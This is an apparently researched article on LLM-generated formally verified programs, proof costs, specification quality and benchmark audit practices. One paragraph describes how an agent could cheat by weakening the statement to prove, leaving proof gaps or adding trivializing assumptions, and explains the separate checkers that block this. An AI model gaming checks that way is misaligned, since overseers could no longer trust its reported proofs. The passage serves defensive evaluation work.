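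In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much can go unchecked in programs labelled "verified". They rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, about 95% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination without any general statement of the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification, and the remaining 3.4% had some other postcondition, which may or may not have been meaningful.

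Their own system requires every verified component to refer to a specification, but its programs still failed hidden tests in 11.5% of cases on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also have caused some. On the second benchmark, the team checked whether each specification accepted right answers and rejected known wrong ones. Of the 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) had specifications that passed these checks.

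A proof that a program's results are correct also doesn't show that the program is fast enough, unless the specification covers speed. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a system that proved programs correct for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. Only six of those programs passed the contest's tests, while 44 ran too slowly and two used too much memory. The researchers had converted the programs from Dafny to Python, which may have made them slower than code written directly in Python.

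### What proofs cost now

Until recently, the main obstacle was producing the proofs. Amrollahi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks with formal specifications. Nearly three-quarters of the programs the models wrote passed the tests, but with up to 50 attempts the models proved only 15% and 19% of all their programs correct.

Later systems do far better. EasyProver, from Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, uses Claude Fable 5. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses an open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rust-Prover, which used Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, "refuted" means that the system proved a statement false.

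| Benchmark | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 188 of 189 proved, 1 refuted | Eureka |
| AlgoVeri | 77 of 77 proved | Eureka |
| NTP4VC | 588 of 600 proved, 9 refuted | EasyProver |
| CLEVER | 113 of the 143 usable tasks proved or refuted | EasyProver |
| VeriContest | All 1,325 statements proved, covering 1,007 problems | Rust-Prover |
| AEGIS | 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 proved | EasyProver |

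These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because VERINA, NTP4VC and VeriContest supplied the program as well as the specification. On AlgoVeri, Eureka had to write both the program and the proof. Eureka cost an average of about 6 cents per task on VERINA and 9 cents on AlgoVeri, at the model's list prices. The median proof in VeriContest cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes. A second run, which tried a cheaper model first, proved everything again at a recorded cost of $643, compared with $1,792 for the first run.

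One VeriContest function reverses the digits of an integer with a loop that moves one digit at a time. To prove a loop correct, the prover needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Claude's invariant was essentially that running the rest of the loop from the current state always gives the expected answer. If this is true at the start and each pass preserves it, it is still true when no digits are left. The proof added about 150 lines of Lean for a loop of a few lines, and took about two minutes.

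An agent could cheat by weakening the statement it has to prove, leaving a gap in the proof, or adding an assumption that makes the proof trivial. Eureka and EasyProver therefore use a separate checker that confirms the statement hasn't changed and rejects gaps and unapproved assumptions. This is like stopping an agent from editing the tests that grade its code.

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the harder part. VeriContest tested GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and found that it wrote correct code for 92% of the problems on its first attempt, but an acceptable specification for only 48%. Current models may do better, but an error in the specification is more serious than a failed proof because the checker won't report it.

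Specifications written for benchmarks have errors too. Eureka refuted the last VERINA task because the task's specification lacked a necessary precondition. Refutation can expose a specification that is too strong, but a weak one only makes the proof easier. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) left out six parts of a large collection of verification tasks, including CLEVER, because these parts either had specifications that a model had translated from informal sources or came partly from code scraped from GitHub.

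Restating a specification for another proof system can also weaken it. Serbanuta and colleagues had to do this for all 1,007 VeriContest problems. They ran 658 of the new versions against the benchmark's right and wrong answers, and every one gave the expected verdict. Agents reviewed 171 of the other 349 and only 40 of the remaining 178, and found no errors.

Most of these benchmarks consist of small, self-contained programs. AEGIS, which uses Rust code translated into Lean, is harder because the proofs must also rule out problems such as numeric overflow. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of those that specified a function's full contract. Even AEGIS excludes common features such as hash tables and code that keeps state between calls. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote formal specifications by hand for six SWE-bench bugs, so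 formal specification is possible for some repository tasks. A specification is much harder to imagine for the pyreverse task, where a correct patch has to draw the right diagram.

### What to publish with a score

Readers can't tell which of these checks a benchmark has passed unless its makers publish the results. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The makers would report what reviewers examined and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done about leaked solutions and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The same report should include control runs with the reference solution and with a program that does nothing.

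Excluding flagged tasks can change scores considerably. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified averaged about 75% overall, but 88% on the tasks Aggarwal did not flag. A reader who sees only the overall score would think the systems fail a quarter of fair tasks, when they fail closer to an eighth.

Current practice falls well short of this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the container it used. One person did all the scoring, so the numbers are rough. Ganhotra also points to internal benchmarks that companies quote at product launches. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on one, Expert-SWE,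 without saying what was in it.

Having several engineers review every task may cost more than a university group can afford. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers examined each of 286 tasks. If each of those 1,430 reviews took half an hour, the total would be over 700 hours of skilled work. Chandra, in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, suggests that a community could bear the costs of better benchmarks more easily than a single organisation.

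The objection applies to some parts of the trail much more than others. Kim ran all of DeepSWE's reference solutions for less than a dollar. If auditors publish their verdict on each task, a second score takes only a recalculation. The audit itself is expensive, but it serves every model later tested on the benchmark. Leakage checks must be repeated for each new model, because it may have been trained on different data.
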